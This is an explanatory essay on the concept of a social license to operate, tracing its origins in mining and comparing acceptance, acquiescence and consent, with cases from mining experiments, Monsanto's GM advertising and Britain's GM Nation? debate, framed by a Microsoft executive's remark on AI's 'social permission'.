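# Social license for AI: public acceptance and legitimate consent

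## What a social license is, and how acceptance differs from legitimacy

A social license is the informal approval of a company or project by the people it affects, beyond any legal permit. Mining companies popularized the phrase around 2000, and firms in forestry, energy and banking use it too. No office issues a social license, and a company usually learns that it lacks one when people block a road, file a lawsuit or press for a law against it.

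The AI industry has begun to talk in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Laurence Fink of the asset manager BlackRock that AI had to do something useful for people, communities and countries. Otherwise, he said, "we will quickly lose even the social permission" to turn energy, a scarce resource, into tokens, the units of text that AI models process and produce (transcript in Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026). He said the tokens would have to improve health, education, public services and the competitiveness of businesses large and small.

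The public can apparently take this permission away, but Nadella did not say who had given it, or when. It depends on good results, and nobody has to ask for it first. People might leave an industry that uses a lot of electricity alone because they like its products, trust the companies, have never heard about the new power plant, or expect an objection to achieve nothing. These reasons all look the same to company executives, and the vocabulary of social license has never distinguished them well.

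### Where the term came from

Most accounts credit the phrase "social license" to James Cooney, an executive at the Canadian gold-mining company Placer Dome, who is said to have used it with World Bank officials in March 1997. Mining was in trouble at the time. In 1996, a waste dam at one of Placer Dome's mines in the Philippines had failed, sending toxic mud into a river and burying a village. In an American poll that year, respondents ranked mining the worst of 24 industries, behind even tobacco.

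Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, established that the phrase is older than Cooney's remark by searching digitized newspapers and writing to early users. The exact phrase appears in a May 1996 doctoral thesis about colleges, in a speech by a Shell director that June, and in comments by the head of National Australia Bank that August. All three used it as if it were already familiar. Henson Moore, the other person whom scholars have credited with the term, told Vanclay in 2018 that he had not invented it.

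Vanclay traced the term further back, to British corporate governance and the chemical industry. Between 1993 and 1995 the Royal Society of Arts in London ran an inquiry called Tomorrow's Company, whose final report used "licence to operate" 14 times to mean public confidence in the legitimacy of a company's business. Mark Goyder, who directed the inquiry, remembered getting the idea from Robert Malpas, a former managing director of BP, who had said it was in use in the extractive industries. In the chemical industry, the term is linked to Responsible Care, a voluntary program of principles that began in Canada. A lawyer who was among the first academics to publish on social license recalled chemical firms using the term while they tried to repair relations with their neighbors, because a bad reputation led to protests and closures. Vanclay could not find out who coined the term and suspects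 nobody ever will.

Both lines of evidence lead back to managers who were worried about their freedom to act. Goyder wrote in 1993 that better measures would make it easier for a business to show what it was achieving "and thus avoid regulation." This evidence suggests that "social license" began as a name for a risk to the company. People soon linked the term to consent, though loosely. In December 1996 an Australian newspaper reported that Jerry Ellis, deputy chairman of the mining company BHP, thought a company needed a "social licence", which the newspaper explained as broad community consent. In the same article Ellis admitted that BHP had not kept a clear focus on the people who suffered the worst sediment from its Ok Tedi mine in Papua New Guinea.

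### Three models

In the late 1990s, managers at the Canadian forestry company MacMillan Bloedel could not find a definition of social license, so they defined it themselves as meeting social expectations beyond what the law requires. According to *The Social Licence to Operate* (2023), there is still no authoritative definition, but the term is most commonly understood to mean ongoing acceptance by stakeholders, especially local people and anyone able to disrupt operations or reduce profits. Three models have shaped most of the research.

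The pyramid came out of mining. Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, two consultants to the industry, published it in 2011 after about a decade of earlier versions by themselves and colleagues. They defined a social license as the level of approval that a company or project gets from its stakeholders. Stuart, Bond and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptualising social licence to operate*, adopt that definition because it is general enough to take in most of the others. The pyramid has four levels:

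| Level | How people stand toward the project | What a company needs to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld or withdrawn | They reject it | |
| Acceptance | They let it go ahead | Legitimacy: it keeps to the community's established norms, legal and customary |
| Approval | They regard it favorably | Credibility: people believe what it tells them, typically after formal negotiation over who will do what |
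| Identification | They treat it as partly their own | Trust: people are willing to risk loss through its actions |

The pyramid is useful to managers because it shows what to work on next, but it describes people's behavior less well. Relations do not necessarily improve in the order of the levels. For example, a community may trust a mine's local manager long before it regards the mine as legitimate. The pyramid also grades how warmly people feel about a project but not whether they could have stopped it, so a town that depends on one employer can reach the top level without ever having had a choice.

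Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social License and Environment Protection*, asked why some companies cut pollution further than the law requires. They studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, all with the same production technology, and carried out about 70 interviews. On average, the mills released 37 percent of the water pollutants that their permits allowed. The researchers' explanation is that a company holds three licenses at once. Regulators, legislators and courts set the terms of the legal license. Investors, lenders and customers set those of the economic license, and neighbors, activists and the wider public set those of the social license. One mill manager told the researchers, "We have to continuously convince the public we have a right to exist." Pressure on one license can spread to another, for example when activists organize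 a boycott or sue over a permit.

The study gives good evidence that managers felt this pressure, but weaker evidence of how much it changed what the mills did. Gunningham and colleagues could not measure the social pressure on each mill, and they say it is often difficult to credit a particular investment to it. They interviewed managers, regulators, activists and industry specialists, so the study mostly describes the license as companies experienced it and includes little from ordinary residents. Pulp mills are also conspicuous, with visible pollution and a strong smell. When the same researchers studied small American trucking firms, which few people notice, they found that social pressure had very little effect on environmental decisions.

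Managers value a social license partly as a reserve of goodwill. One pulp mill manager spoke of building relationships "in times of peace" because spills and tank failures would come. *Business and Society*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, gives the example of the clothing company Gap. When allegations of child labor at an Indian supplier emerged in 2007, a range of outside groups defended Gap because it had made reasonable checks. This goodwill did not extend to everything Gap did, and trade unions later said they were disappointed by its position after the Rana Plaza disaster in Bangladesh.

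The triangle comes from research on renewable energy. Most people told pollsters that they liked wind power, yet developers struggled to build wind farms. *Social Acceptance of Renewable Energy Innovation* (Wuestenhagen, Wolsink and Buerer, 2007) separated three kinds of acceptance that the polls had not distinguished. Socio-political acceptance is the general attitude of the public, policymakers and organized interests to a technology and the policies behind it. Community acceptance is the acceptance of a particular project by residents and local authorities. Market acceptance is the willingness of consumers to buy and of investors to invest. A person can give one kind and refuse another, for instance by buying wind power while opposing turbines nearby. People who support wind power in a poll but oppose a local wind farm are therefore not necessarily confused or selfish, because the poll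 and the project involve different kinds of acceptance.

Thomson and Boutilier treat the license as a result that a company has to earn, while Gunningham and colleagues treat it as a cause, a pressure that explains what companies do. The triangle model describes who gives acceptance and where. A company that says it "has" a social license could therefore mean that the neighbors like it, that it feels bound by their expectations, or that its product sells.

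### Two senses of legitimacy

All three models rely on the idea of legitimacy, as does most writing on social license. The word has two meanings that are easy to confuse because each is well established in its own field.

Researchers who study organizations mostly use "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy, the belief that a company or authority acts rightfully. The sociologist Mark Suchman gave what has become the standard definition in 1995, describing legitimacy as a generalized perception that an organization's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and values of some social group. Researchers can measure this perception by asking people, and a company can improve it by behaving better or by improving its publicity.

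When political philosophers discuss legitimacy, they usually mean normative legitimacy, which is the right of a company or authority to act as it does, whatever people believe about it. A survey cannot settle whether that right exists. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that nobody comes under political power without consenting to it, and that people consent tacitly by living in a country and using its roads. David Hume replied that a poor peasant with no foreign language and no savings has no real choice about staying. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who does not consent to the captain's rule just because he doesn't jump into the sea. Philosophers still disagree about whether legitimacy depends on consent, and some base it on fair procedures or good government instead, but all of these views require more than the absence of complaint.

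Ethicists of technology make a similar distinction between acceptance and acceptability. Moesker, Pesch and Doorn (2024), in *Making sense of acceptance and acceptability*, reviewed widely cited research on energy technologies and found that ethicists tend to treat acceptance as a plain fact, which includes cases where a community merely tolerates a technology. Ethical acceptability is a judgment about how things ought to be, based on moral values, a professional code or the law. One of the reviewed papers warns that people put up with all sorts of unwanted outcomes once a technology is in place, so their acceptance afterward does not show that the plan was acceptable beforehand. In innovation research, however, "acceptability" often means only a customer's willingness to try a product, and many papers use the two words interchangeably.

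Perceived legitimacy can differ from normative legitimacy in either direction. Many people may believe a company is acting rightfully when it has hidden test results and has no right to go ahead. A fairly elected council may have the right to put a waste plant where it is needed, even if the town thinks it doesn't.

In the pyramid, legitimacy is the lowest threshold. A project that crosses it has gained acceptance but has not yet reached the higher levels of approval and identification. Much of political theory treats legitimacy as a demanding standard that even a popular project can fail. A mining company can therefore call a mine legitimate while its critics call it illegitimate, even if they agree on every fact. The company means that it has kept to local norms and that people are letting it work, while the critics mean that nobody with a right to decide ever agreed.

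*The Normativity of Social Licence* (2023) finds that it is hard to justify the step from the factual sense of social license, that enough people accept a project, to the moral sense, that the company has a right to proceed. Both advocates and critics of the concept assume this step is easy. Calling the license a metaphor for an official permit does not justify the step. An official permit changes what its holder may do because a body with authority issued it, and whether those who grant a social license have such authority is still in question.

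### Acceptance, support, acquiescence and consent

Four terms describe how people respond to a project that goes ahead. Acceptance means putting up with the project and not acting against it, for whatever reason. Support means actively favoring it. Acquiescence is acceptance by people who see no real chance of refusing or who find objecting too burdensome. Consent is informed agreement by people who could have refused.

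When a company wants to dig a copper mine near a village, some residents may support the mine while others only accept it. A garage owner who expects to repair the company's trucks might support the mine and speak for it at every meeting. A retired teacher who expects some noise but thinks it will be bearable might accept the mine and stay home on meeting nights.

A tenant farmer waters cattle from the stream that runs off the hill and fears that mining would damage it. But the lease is up for renewal, the landlord is selling land to the company, and the ministry has never turned down a mining permit in the district. The farmer stays at home too, which is acquiescence.

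The hill itself belongs to a grazing cooperative, which can legally refuse the mine. Its members hire their own hydrologist, read the report and refuse the first offer because the waste pond has no lining. After the company redesigns the pond, the members vote to let the mine go ahead. They have consented to it, knowing that they could have kept their pasture.

All four have accepted the mine in the broad sense, which includes acquiescence, since none of them acts against it. Support and consent are separate. A member of the cooperative may vote yes without enthusiasm, because the grazing is poor and the price is fair. The garage owner is enthusiastic but has not consented, having never had the power to refuse, and may not know about the waste pond. Survey respondents also answer differently when researchers ask whether they accept a project and whether they support it. The teacher and the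 farmer differ in what they would do if they could refuse with little risk. With a secure lease and a free lawyer, the farmer would object immediately, while the teacher would still stay at home.

A definition of social license based on the power to disrupt a project does not distinguish approval from disapproval that people suppress or cannot act on. In Stuart and colleagues' model, a person takes in information, forms perceptions of the project and judges it, but the judgment affects the company only if the person acts on it and has some power over the outcome. If people suppress a negative judgment or lack that power, operations continue as if they approved. Communities that are poor, divided or marginal may be unable to withdraw a license at all, however strongly they reject the project. Vanclay similarly argues that while open protest shows that a company has no social license, the absence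 of protest does not show that it has one.

Some writers have responded by building the power to refuse into the definition. On the rights-based view that Stuart and colleagues describe, affected communities have a right to grant permission and to withdraw it. This view is modeled on free, prior and informed consent, the standard for decisions that affect Indigenous peoples. It requires that people agree without coercion, before work starts and with full information. By that standard, the company in the example has a license from the cooperative but not from the farmer. The stricter definition also requires settling who "the community" is, a question that Nigel Bankes, a Canadian legal scholar, raises about the word "social." In the example, the cooperative owns the hill, but the stream runs through the village and past the towns below it, so the community may include people who live there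 too.

In these terms, Nadella's "social permission" is acceptance, and it depends on results. The public can withdraw it through political pressure, as it has with other industries, so the warning is serious for Microsoft. But an AI company could fully meet Nadella's condition by using the electricity to improve clinics and schools, while a household beside the power plant was still in the tenant farmer's position.

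## How companies gain acceptance: fair treatment, trust and promises

Much of the research on why people accept a mine near their homes comes from Australia, where CSIRO, the national science agency, has studied the question for more than a decade. It has found that acceptance depends heavily on whether people trust the company, and that trust depends partly on how the company's staff treat them.

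### How treatment shapes trust

Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*, proposed a model that later researchers have tested and extended. They measured opinion in an Australian mining region more than once. They asked about the mine's effects on social infrastructure, such as housing, medical care and community facilities, which come under strain when a large workforce moves in. They also asked about the quality of people's contact with company staff and about procedural fairness, meaning that a company hears people, treats them with respect and gives them reasons.

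Moffat and Zhang then used path analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much one thing affects another through a third. Strain on local services, quality of contact and procedural fairness all affected acceptance through trust. Suppose a resident waits three weeks for a doctor because mine workers have filled the appointment book. In the model, the wait lowers acceptance because it leads the resident to conclude that the company doesn't care what happens to the town and probably can't be relied on to protect the groundwater either. A neighbor who complained about truck noise and got a prompt, honest answer may conclude the opposite.

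A longitudinal study is better evidence of causation than a single survey, because people's later opinions cannot have caused their earlier ones. But it cannot rule out every other explanation. For example, having a sister who works for a mining company may lead someone to rate its staff as fair, trust the company and accept its mine.

Kleene's master's thesis, *On granting a social license to operate* (2020), found the same chain near a mine in southern Portugal, using data gathered for a consultancy project. Kleene split trust into two beliefs, that the company is honest and that it is competent, and each accounted for part of the effect. The mine's benefits influenced acceptance more than its harms did. There are still few studies, though. *Exploring the effect of procedural fairness on the social license to operate* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of fairness and acceptance,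 drew on ten studies published between 2008 and 2022.

Even if the model correctly explains acceptance, it explains little about consent. It measures fairness only in people's dealings with the company. Dumbrell, Adamson and colleagues (2021), in *How do natural resource dependent firms gain and lose a social licence*, point out that Moffat and Zhang did not consider how public authorities decide to grant mining rights. Residents could therefore rate a company as very fair even if the ministry had signed the lease before anyone in town heard of it.

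Trust can also replace information. People who trust a company have less reason to read its water study or hire someone to check it. That is often sensible, since nobody has time to check everything, but the trust may be misplaced. The model measures what people believe about the company, not whether they are right.

### The letter experiment

To test whether a company can raise acceptance by changing what it tells people, researchers have to vary only the message. McCrea, Walton and Measham (2018) did this in *Stakeholder engagement processes for mining projects*, using letters from an invented company, Nortor Mining Corporation. They did the work at CSIRO for the Australian government, which wanted to improve public confidence in and acceptance of the minerals industry.

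The participants were adults living outside the big cities in five mining states. They imagined that they lived near a town called Sanstwel, where Nortor wanted to open a small project at least 10 kilometers from the nearest home. Each person read one of four letters, chosen at random:

- a basic letter, which described the project and invited residents to an information session
- the basic letter plus a paragraph on jobs, which cited independent research predicting 200 to 400 ongoing local jobs
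- the basic letter plus a longer passage on governance and engagement
- the basic letter plus both additions

The researchers also randomly assigned people to read about a project involving iron ore, coal, metals for batteries and electronics, or coal seam gas.

In the governance passage, Nortor proposed a Community Working Committee with five residents, two council representatives and two people from the company. Residents would have a majority and the committee would publish its minutes, but its role was to help the company, the council and the community talk to one another. The letter also described the environmental laws that Nortor had to obey, the heavy penalties for breaking them and the government's plan to invite public comments. Nortor assured residents that their concerns and suggestions "will be heard and addressed." The letter did not give the committee or anyone else in Sanstwel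 the power to stop the mine.

Participants then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "not sure." The table compares everyone who read the governance passage with everyone who did not, and does the same for the jobs paragraph. The averages come from the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science's *Stakeholder engagement processes for mining final report* (2019), the government's published version of the study. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, one that chance alone would rarely produce.

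| | No governance passage | Governance passage | No jobs paragraph | Jobs paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the company | 4.0 | 4.3* | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Company seems open and honest | 4.4 | 4.6* | 4.4 | 4.6* |
| Town would get a fair share of benefits | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.5* |
| Acceptance of the project | 4.2 | 4.4* | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Intention to oppose it | 3.7 | 3.5* | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Intention to participate | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
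| Intention to seek information | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The study reports a sample of 1,221 people, but the groups that read the four letters had 280, 280, 281 and 280 members, which adds up to 1,121. The groups for the four kinds of project also total 1,121, so 1,221 is probably a misprint.

The governance passage raised trust by 0.3 points and acceptance by 0.2, and lowered the intention to oppose the project by 0.2. These effects are small, with the average answer moving from just above "not sure" to slightly higher. Where people lived made more difference to acceptance, which averaged 4.6 in Western Australia, which has a large mining industry, and 4.0 in New South Wales.

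McCrea and colleagues conclude that information on governance raises acceptance more than information on jobs. The experiment supports this only weakly. The jobs paragraph raised acceptance by 0.1 points and the governance passage by 0.2. Only the second gain is statistically significant, but the two are close and the study reports no direct test of the difference. The researchers acknowledge that the jobs on offer were fairly modest. The governance passage was also much longer, although they think its content mattered more than its length.

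A statistical model of the participants' answers suggested the opposite. It accounted for 71 percent of the variation in acceptance, and the belief that the mine would bring benefits was the most important influence overall. Jobs could therefore still matter more than fair procedures to most people. One paragraph about jobs may not change many minds.

The clearer result is that a promise alone changed people's ratings. The passage raised ratings of procedural fairness from 4.4 to 4.7, although Nortor was fictional and the process being rated had not taken place. On that basis, participants became slightly more willing to accept the mine. A company that meant to ignore its committee could make the same promise and get the same result.

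Such promises can still be useful to residents. If a company promises to publish minutes but doesn't, people can point to the letter, whereas the basic letter commits the company to almost nothing. McCrea and colleagues see the letter as a starting point for further engagement. But the experiment ended with the questionnaire, so it did not show whether the extra acceptance would last once people had attended some meetings, or how they would react to a broken promise.

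The passage also made people less inclined to oppose the project without making them more inclined to take part. Some may have felt they could leave the matter to the committee. But the questions on participation are an imperfect test, because they combined applying to join the committee with contributing to the project and helping it succeed. A resident who planned to join the committee and argue against the mine would have scored low on two of the three. The study's results do not show that the information encouraged people to find out more, although its summary says it did.

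The measure of acceptance has a similar problem. It averages people's answers on whether they would tolerate, accept, approve and embrace the mine, which combines most levels of Thomson and Boutilier's pyramid into one number. A score of 4.4 could come from a town of mild supporters, or from one where people would tolerate the mine but never embrace it.

*What procedures matter to social acceptance of mining* (2024) reports an experiment in Peru that tested procedures giving people more power. It used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge imaginary projects whose features vary at random. Projects were more likely to win acceptance if the company listened to local opinions and respected them, whatever benefits it offered, although the effect depended on the environmental risk. Consultation before the project also helped somewhat when it included a vote, compared with consultation without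 a vote or no consultation. People apparently notice whether a procedure lets them decide anything. The Australian letters could not reveal this, because none of them offered a vote.

### What 47 real projects had in common

Dumbrell and colleagues looked for patterns in 47 published case studies of real projects from 25 countries. Most were about mines, but some were about pulp mills, fish farms in Tasmania and genetically modified eggplant in Bangladesh. In 11 cases the company had kept its social license. In the other 36 it had lost the license, was at risk of losing it, or had never had one.

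The researchers used qualitative comparative analysis because ordinary statistics would have been little help with so few cases that differed so much. The method treats each case as a combination of conditions and looks for logical patterns across the whole set. A condition is necessary if it is present every time the outcome occurs, and sufficient if the outcome occurs every time the condition is present. For example, water is necessary for growing tomatoes but not sufficient, because a watered plant can still die of frost.

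One member of the team scored every case on ten conditions, including economic benefits, consultation, media coverage and protests. Each score was 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, depending on how fully the condition applied. For consultation, a company got 0 if it reported only what the law required or just tried to persuade people of the project's merits. It got 0.67 if it shared relevant information but did not actively use people's feedback, and 1 if it adopted the feedback. The researchers counted a condition as necessary only if its consistency with the outcome was at least 0.9 out of 1.

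None of the ten conditions was necessary for keeping a license or for losing one. One combination, however, reliably went with keeping it: economic benefits that outweighed the costs, adequate consultation and little media coverage, together with either few protests or a lack of well-defined, enforced private property rights. A simpler count, which treats scores of 0.67 and 1 as "present," shows how the cases divided:

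| Condition present | License kept (11 cases) | License threatened, lost or never obtained (36 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Economic benefits outweighed costs | 11 | 21 |
| Adequate consultation | 11 | 6 |
| Little media coverage | 11 | 5 |
| Substantial environmental change | 11 | 31 |

Consultation looks very effective here, since every company that kept its license had consulted adequately and few of the others had. But a score of 0.67 was enough to count as adequate, so some of these companies may have kept residents informed without acting on anything they said.

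Media coverage is harder to interpret. Complaints tend to attract reporters, but a lack of coverage, like a lack of protest, does not show that residents were content. They may have lived far from any newsroom. Dumbrell and colleagues treat coverage as a sign of how much interest a project attracts. When they repeated the analysis without media coverage and protests, benefits and consultation were still associated with keeping a license, though slightly less consistently. The result therefore does not depend entirely on the absence of coverage or protest.

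An analysis built on published studies also cannot distinguish agreement from silence. The researchers counted a license as kept when the studies described a project as having acceptance or approval, and they note that a lost license is much easier to identify than one a company still holds. Studies report blockades, but they probably miss a family that resents the mine and says nothing.

The finding on property rights makes this more troubling. In 10 of the 11 cases where the company kept its license, the land or water affected did not have well-defined and enforced private property rights. It might have been open to anyone, the state might have been free to allocate it, or the authorities might have ignored its customary users. Dumbrell and colleagues offer the innocent explanation that people mostly use the term "social license" in disputes about shared resources. But they also observe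 that where no institution enforces rights, companies can ignore them with few consequences, and people have little capacity to withdraw a license. Two of the 11 cases, a gold-mining district in Ghana and a cement project in Guatemala, counted as successes despite substantial protests.

### Risk management or leverage

Critics see findings like these as evidence that social license is a way for companies to manage risk. A company that learns which letter lowers opposition can send it without changing anything about the mine. John Owen and Deanna Kemp, who study mining and its effects on communities, argued in 2013 that social license puts perceptions first and a company's actual contribution to development second. Kleene's thesis suggests how this can work in practice, since it lists possible savings on "unnecessary" community programs as one benefit to companies of knowing what produces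 acceptance.

Murrey, Jackson and Volonterio (2023), in *Social Licence to Operate*, quote Owen and Kemp and take the criticism further. They examined nine influential works on social license and the literature around them, and looked for connections between the researchers and the industry. In their view, the idea of social license continues a colonial pattern, because it invites people to discuss how a mine should operate and makes it harder for them to imagine a future without one. They also note that talk of social license replaces consent with "acceptance" and "approval," while free, prior and informed consent requires fairly formal procedures. Their essay is about ideas and the people who promoted them, so it has little information on how any particular community fared.

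Defenders of the concept reply that it gives communities leverage. In a passage quoted by Murrey and colleagues, James Cooney, the Placer Dome executive, later explained that mining companies had needed the concept because local communities were attracting "support and assistance from influential allies abroad," which could damage companies' finances and reputations. On this account, companies adopted the idea because communities had already gained some power over them. Once a company has said that it needs a social license, opponents can publicly ask who granted it or announce that they have withdrawn it. The subtitle of *The Social Licence to Operate* calls the concept both an "activist weapon" and an "industry shield."

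The two views are compatible, because a company has a risk to manage only if the community can harm its business. They differ over how much communities gain from the arrangement. Murrey and colleagues accept that opposition can make a project impractical or unprofitable, even where residents have no legal veto, but they regard the changes companies make in response as mostly for show.

Dumbrell and colleagues checked whether the project in each of the 47 cases was scaled back, delayed or stopped, either by the company's choice or because the rules changed. This happened in 12 of the 36 cases where the license was lost or at risk, and in none of the 11 where it was secure. Projects therefore seem to change seriously only when the license is lost or at risk, but even then two-thirds carried on with minor changes or none. Some of those companies may have changed course later, since each case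 study covers a limited period.

This kind of leverage also favors people who can attract attention, and those who live further from the project can be overlooked entirely. Meesters, Wostyn and colleagues found in *The Social Licence to Operate and the legitimacy of resource extraction* that research on social license tends to focus on local stakeholders. Dumbrell and colleagues warn that affected people could suffer if governments increasingly rely on social license to control companies without backing it up with other forms of regulation.

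## How consultation turns into persuasion: the record of biotechnology

In the Australian letter experiment, an invented mining company won a little more acceptance by promising to listen. Real companies and governments may keep that promise by holding the meetings, and then use the meetings mainly to change people's minds. Consultation can become persuasion in four steps:

1. The organizer makes the decision, or most of it, before asking anyone.
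2. The organizer narrows the question to whether the product is safe, which leaves out who needs it, who profits from it and who could stop it later.
3. Officials or company staff put objections down to ignorance and respond with more information.
4. The organizer judges the exercise by how many people have come around.

Consultation can turn into persuasion without bad faith. A plant scientist who is convinced that a new crop is harmless will easily see a worried shopper as someone who hasn't heard the facts yet. Biotechnology offers unusually good evidence of how this happens, because someone leaked the private polls of Monsanto, then the leading company in genetically modified (GM) crops, and independent researchers evaluated a national debate on those crops in Britain.

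### Who has the power and who has the facts

Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to the US housing department, thought that officials used the word "participation" for very different things. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), she ranked them by how much power citizens have over the result:

| Rungs, from the bottom | Arnstein's name for the group | What happens |
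|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation, 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Officials set out to "educate" or "cure" the participants |
| 3. Informing, 4. Consultation, 5. Placation | Tokenism | People hear, speak or advise, but officials decide |
| 6. Partnership, 7. Delegated power, 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | People negotiate as partners, hold most of the seats or run the program |

Her examples came from American antipoverty and urban renewal programs. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents spent an hour discussing where to put six playgrounds for small children. The neighborhood was half black and half white, but the city proposed four playgrounds for the white district and two for the black one. When black representatives pointed this out, an official gave a long technical answer about available property and costs per square foot. Most of the residents clearly didn't understand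 the answer, but they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that the budget allowed a fairer distribution.

Surveys can mislead less obviously. Poor mothers kept telling interviewers that they most wanted playgrounds. Nobody had told them what else was possible, so they asked for something small that they might get. Arnstein suspected they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was an option.

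Arnstein saw value in the middle rungs, and called informing people potentially the most important first step. She also admitted that a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs. But the ladder measures only how much power the participants have, not whether they are the right people to have it. A residents' committee with full control of a project can ignore a town downstream that has no representative on it.

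Nearly half a century later, residents of western Victoria, in Australia, described something close to Arnstein's third rung. *The effect of community consultation on perceptions of a proposed mine* (Walsh, van der Plank and Behrens, 2017) examines the consultation over a large open-cut mineral sands mine planned for farmland there. The company held public meetings, opened an information office and met the state's legal requirements for consultation. Most of the officials and businesspeople interviewed thought consultation was meant to provide information, and some called the company's efforts fair or thorough. Most of the residents were dissatisfied. They complained that the meetings left little room for discussion, and several felt powerless to stop or change the project. Two had been comfortable with mining until they dealt with the company.

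Local officials and businesspeople thought that quiet residents weren't interested, but residents described people who had given up, who distrusted the company or who refused its calls as a protest. A company that relied on the officials' view would have counted acquiescence, and even some opposition, as indifference. The study is small, with only 32 of 97 questionnaires returned and nine residents among the 20 interviewees. It cannot show how common this kind of silence is, but it shows that people who work locally can misread it.

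Officials can misread objections too. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes the deficit model, which holds that people disagree with official positions simply because they don't know the technical facts. Anyone who believes this will see information as the remedy, and if people are still opposed after a meeting, will conclude that somebody explained things badly.

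The British sociologist Brian Wynne became the model's best-known critic through research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwest England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain left radioactive cesium on the hills, and the government restricted the movement and sale of sheep. Government scientists expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, based on how cesium behaves in clay soils. But in the acid, peaty soil of the hills, the grass kept taking up cesium, and some restrictions lasted until 2012. The scientists also gave advice that made little sense on a hill farm, because they had not asked the farmers how their sheep grazed.

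Wynne concluded that the experts also lacked knowledge, and that the farmers were judging the institution as well as the science. Many of the farmers lived near the Sellafield nuclear site, remembered a reactor fire there in 1957 and thought officials had been secretive about it. People who can't check a measurement themselves have good reason to ask whether those who made it were honest and competent in the past.

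British officials partly accepted this after the mad cow crisis of the 1990s, when public confidence in official assurances about food collapsed. Rowe and colleagues describe how policymakers' concern shifted from a deficit of knowledge to a deficit of trust. This is an improvement, but officials can still treat the public as the problem if they try to restore trust without asking whether their agency deserves it.

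The older version of the model has also survived. *Beyond public acceptance* (Stephanides, Chilvers and colleagues, 2025) reviews British policy on low-carbon energy and finds that it still relies heavily on information and money to win people over. The paper argues that when officials do seek the public's views, they often do so "to justify largely pre-ordained decisions."

### Monsanto's advertisements

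When Monsanto began its British advertising campaign in the summer of 1998, American soybeans, with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, were already arriving in Europe, and shoppers had no easy way to avoid them. The company spent £1 million on press advertisements about the safety and benefits of GM food. The advertisements were more open than most corporate publicity. According to Marketing Week's *Monsanto ad to face ASA investigation*, the company even invited readers to contact its opponents for another opinion.

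Environmental groups and members of the public complained about Monsanto's ads to the Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates British advertising. In August 1999 it upheld four complaints and, according to Monsanto (1999), rejected nine. In two of the four, Monsanto had implied that more than 20 countries, including Britain, had approved its GM potatoes and tomatoes, though it corrected those ads before it heard of the complaints. In another, it had quoted academics without making clear that experts disagreed about whether genetic modification was just an extension of traditional plant breeding.

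The remaining complaint was about safety. Monsanto had claimed to have tested its crops rigorously throughout 20 years of work in biotechnology. *Watchdog tells Monsanto to stop making GM safety claim* (McCann, 1999) reported that the regulator took scientific advice and found that until 1983 the company had been developing its techniques and had not studied their effects on people or the environment. A spokesman said that the regulator objected to statements of fact that Monsanto could not support, but had no problem with the company clearly stating its beliefs.

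Monsanto was also careless when quoting others. Tasker (1998), in *Gill's fury at Monsanto ad*, reported that the company had withdrawn an ad that misquoted Ben Gill, the president of the National Farmers Union. Monsanto had inserted the word "greatest" into Gill's remark about the potential of biotechnology and cut part of the original.

Meanwhile, the polling firm Greenberg Research was measuring British opinion for Monsanto, and its results leaked to Greenpeace. BioWorld reported that the share of people who found GM food unacceptable rose from 38 percent in October 1997 to 51 percent in September 1998. A third of the public was now extremely negative, up from a fifth.

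The ads clearly did not stop the decline, but these figures do not show whether they slowed it or sped it up. The share of respondents with negative feelings about the term "genetic modification" had already risen from 36 to 44 percent between October 1997 and May 1998, before the campaign, and reached 50 percent in September. The pollsters attributed much of the decline to mad cow disease. They also reported that supermarkets were angry with Monsanto for leaving them to win over the public.

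A result from the firm's earlier focus groups is harder to explain with the deficit model. Support for Monsanto's products fell when the researchers said that British food safety agencies had approved the seed. People who had recently lost faith in official assurances about beef may have taken another one as a warning. The leaked text appears in *Leaked memo shows "collapse of public support" for GM crops*, from the environmental news service edie.

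Monsanto did better with the audience it had chosen for its ads, which edie calls the "upper socio-economic segment" of British society. The pollsters found growing support among members of parliament, civil servants and the elite. These people might influence the company's permits, but it was losing support among the people who were supposed to eat the food. Elite support might have been enough for a mine, but Monsanto also needed supermarkets to stock its products. One retailer complained to the pollsters that stores had not had a choice about selling them.

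In October 1999, as European markets were closing to Monsanto, its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference in London by video that the company had thought its job was to persuade and that "too often we forgot to listen," as Specter (2000) reported in *The Pharmageddon Riddle*. The Swiss company Novartis had by then stopped using GM ingredients in its Gerber baby food. Its chief executive, Daniel Vasella, still supported the technology, but he told Specter that "no company can prosper by telling customers what is good for them."

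### GM Nation?

The British government then tried asking people before it decided. In the summer of 2003 it paid for GM Nation?, a national debate on whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. An advisory commission had recommended the debate, and an independent board with members from across the range of opinion ran it.

In November 2002 the board held nine workshops to find out what the public wanted to discuss, rather than limiting the debate to safety. Eight of them were with people who had not been involved in the controversy. Over six weeks the following summer, an estimated 20,000 people went to more than 600 open meetings, and the organizers received 36,557 completed questionnaires. The campaign group GMWatch reproduced the results from the official report in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (GMWatch, 2003). Of the respondents, 54 percent never wanted GM crops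 in Britain, and only 8 percent were happy to eat GM food. Another question found that 93 percent thought profit drove the technology more than the public interest did.

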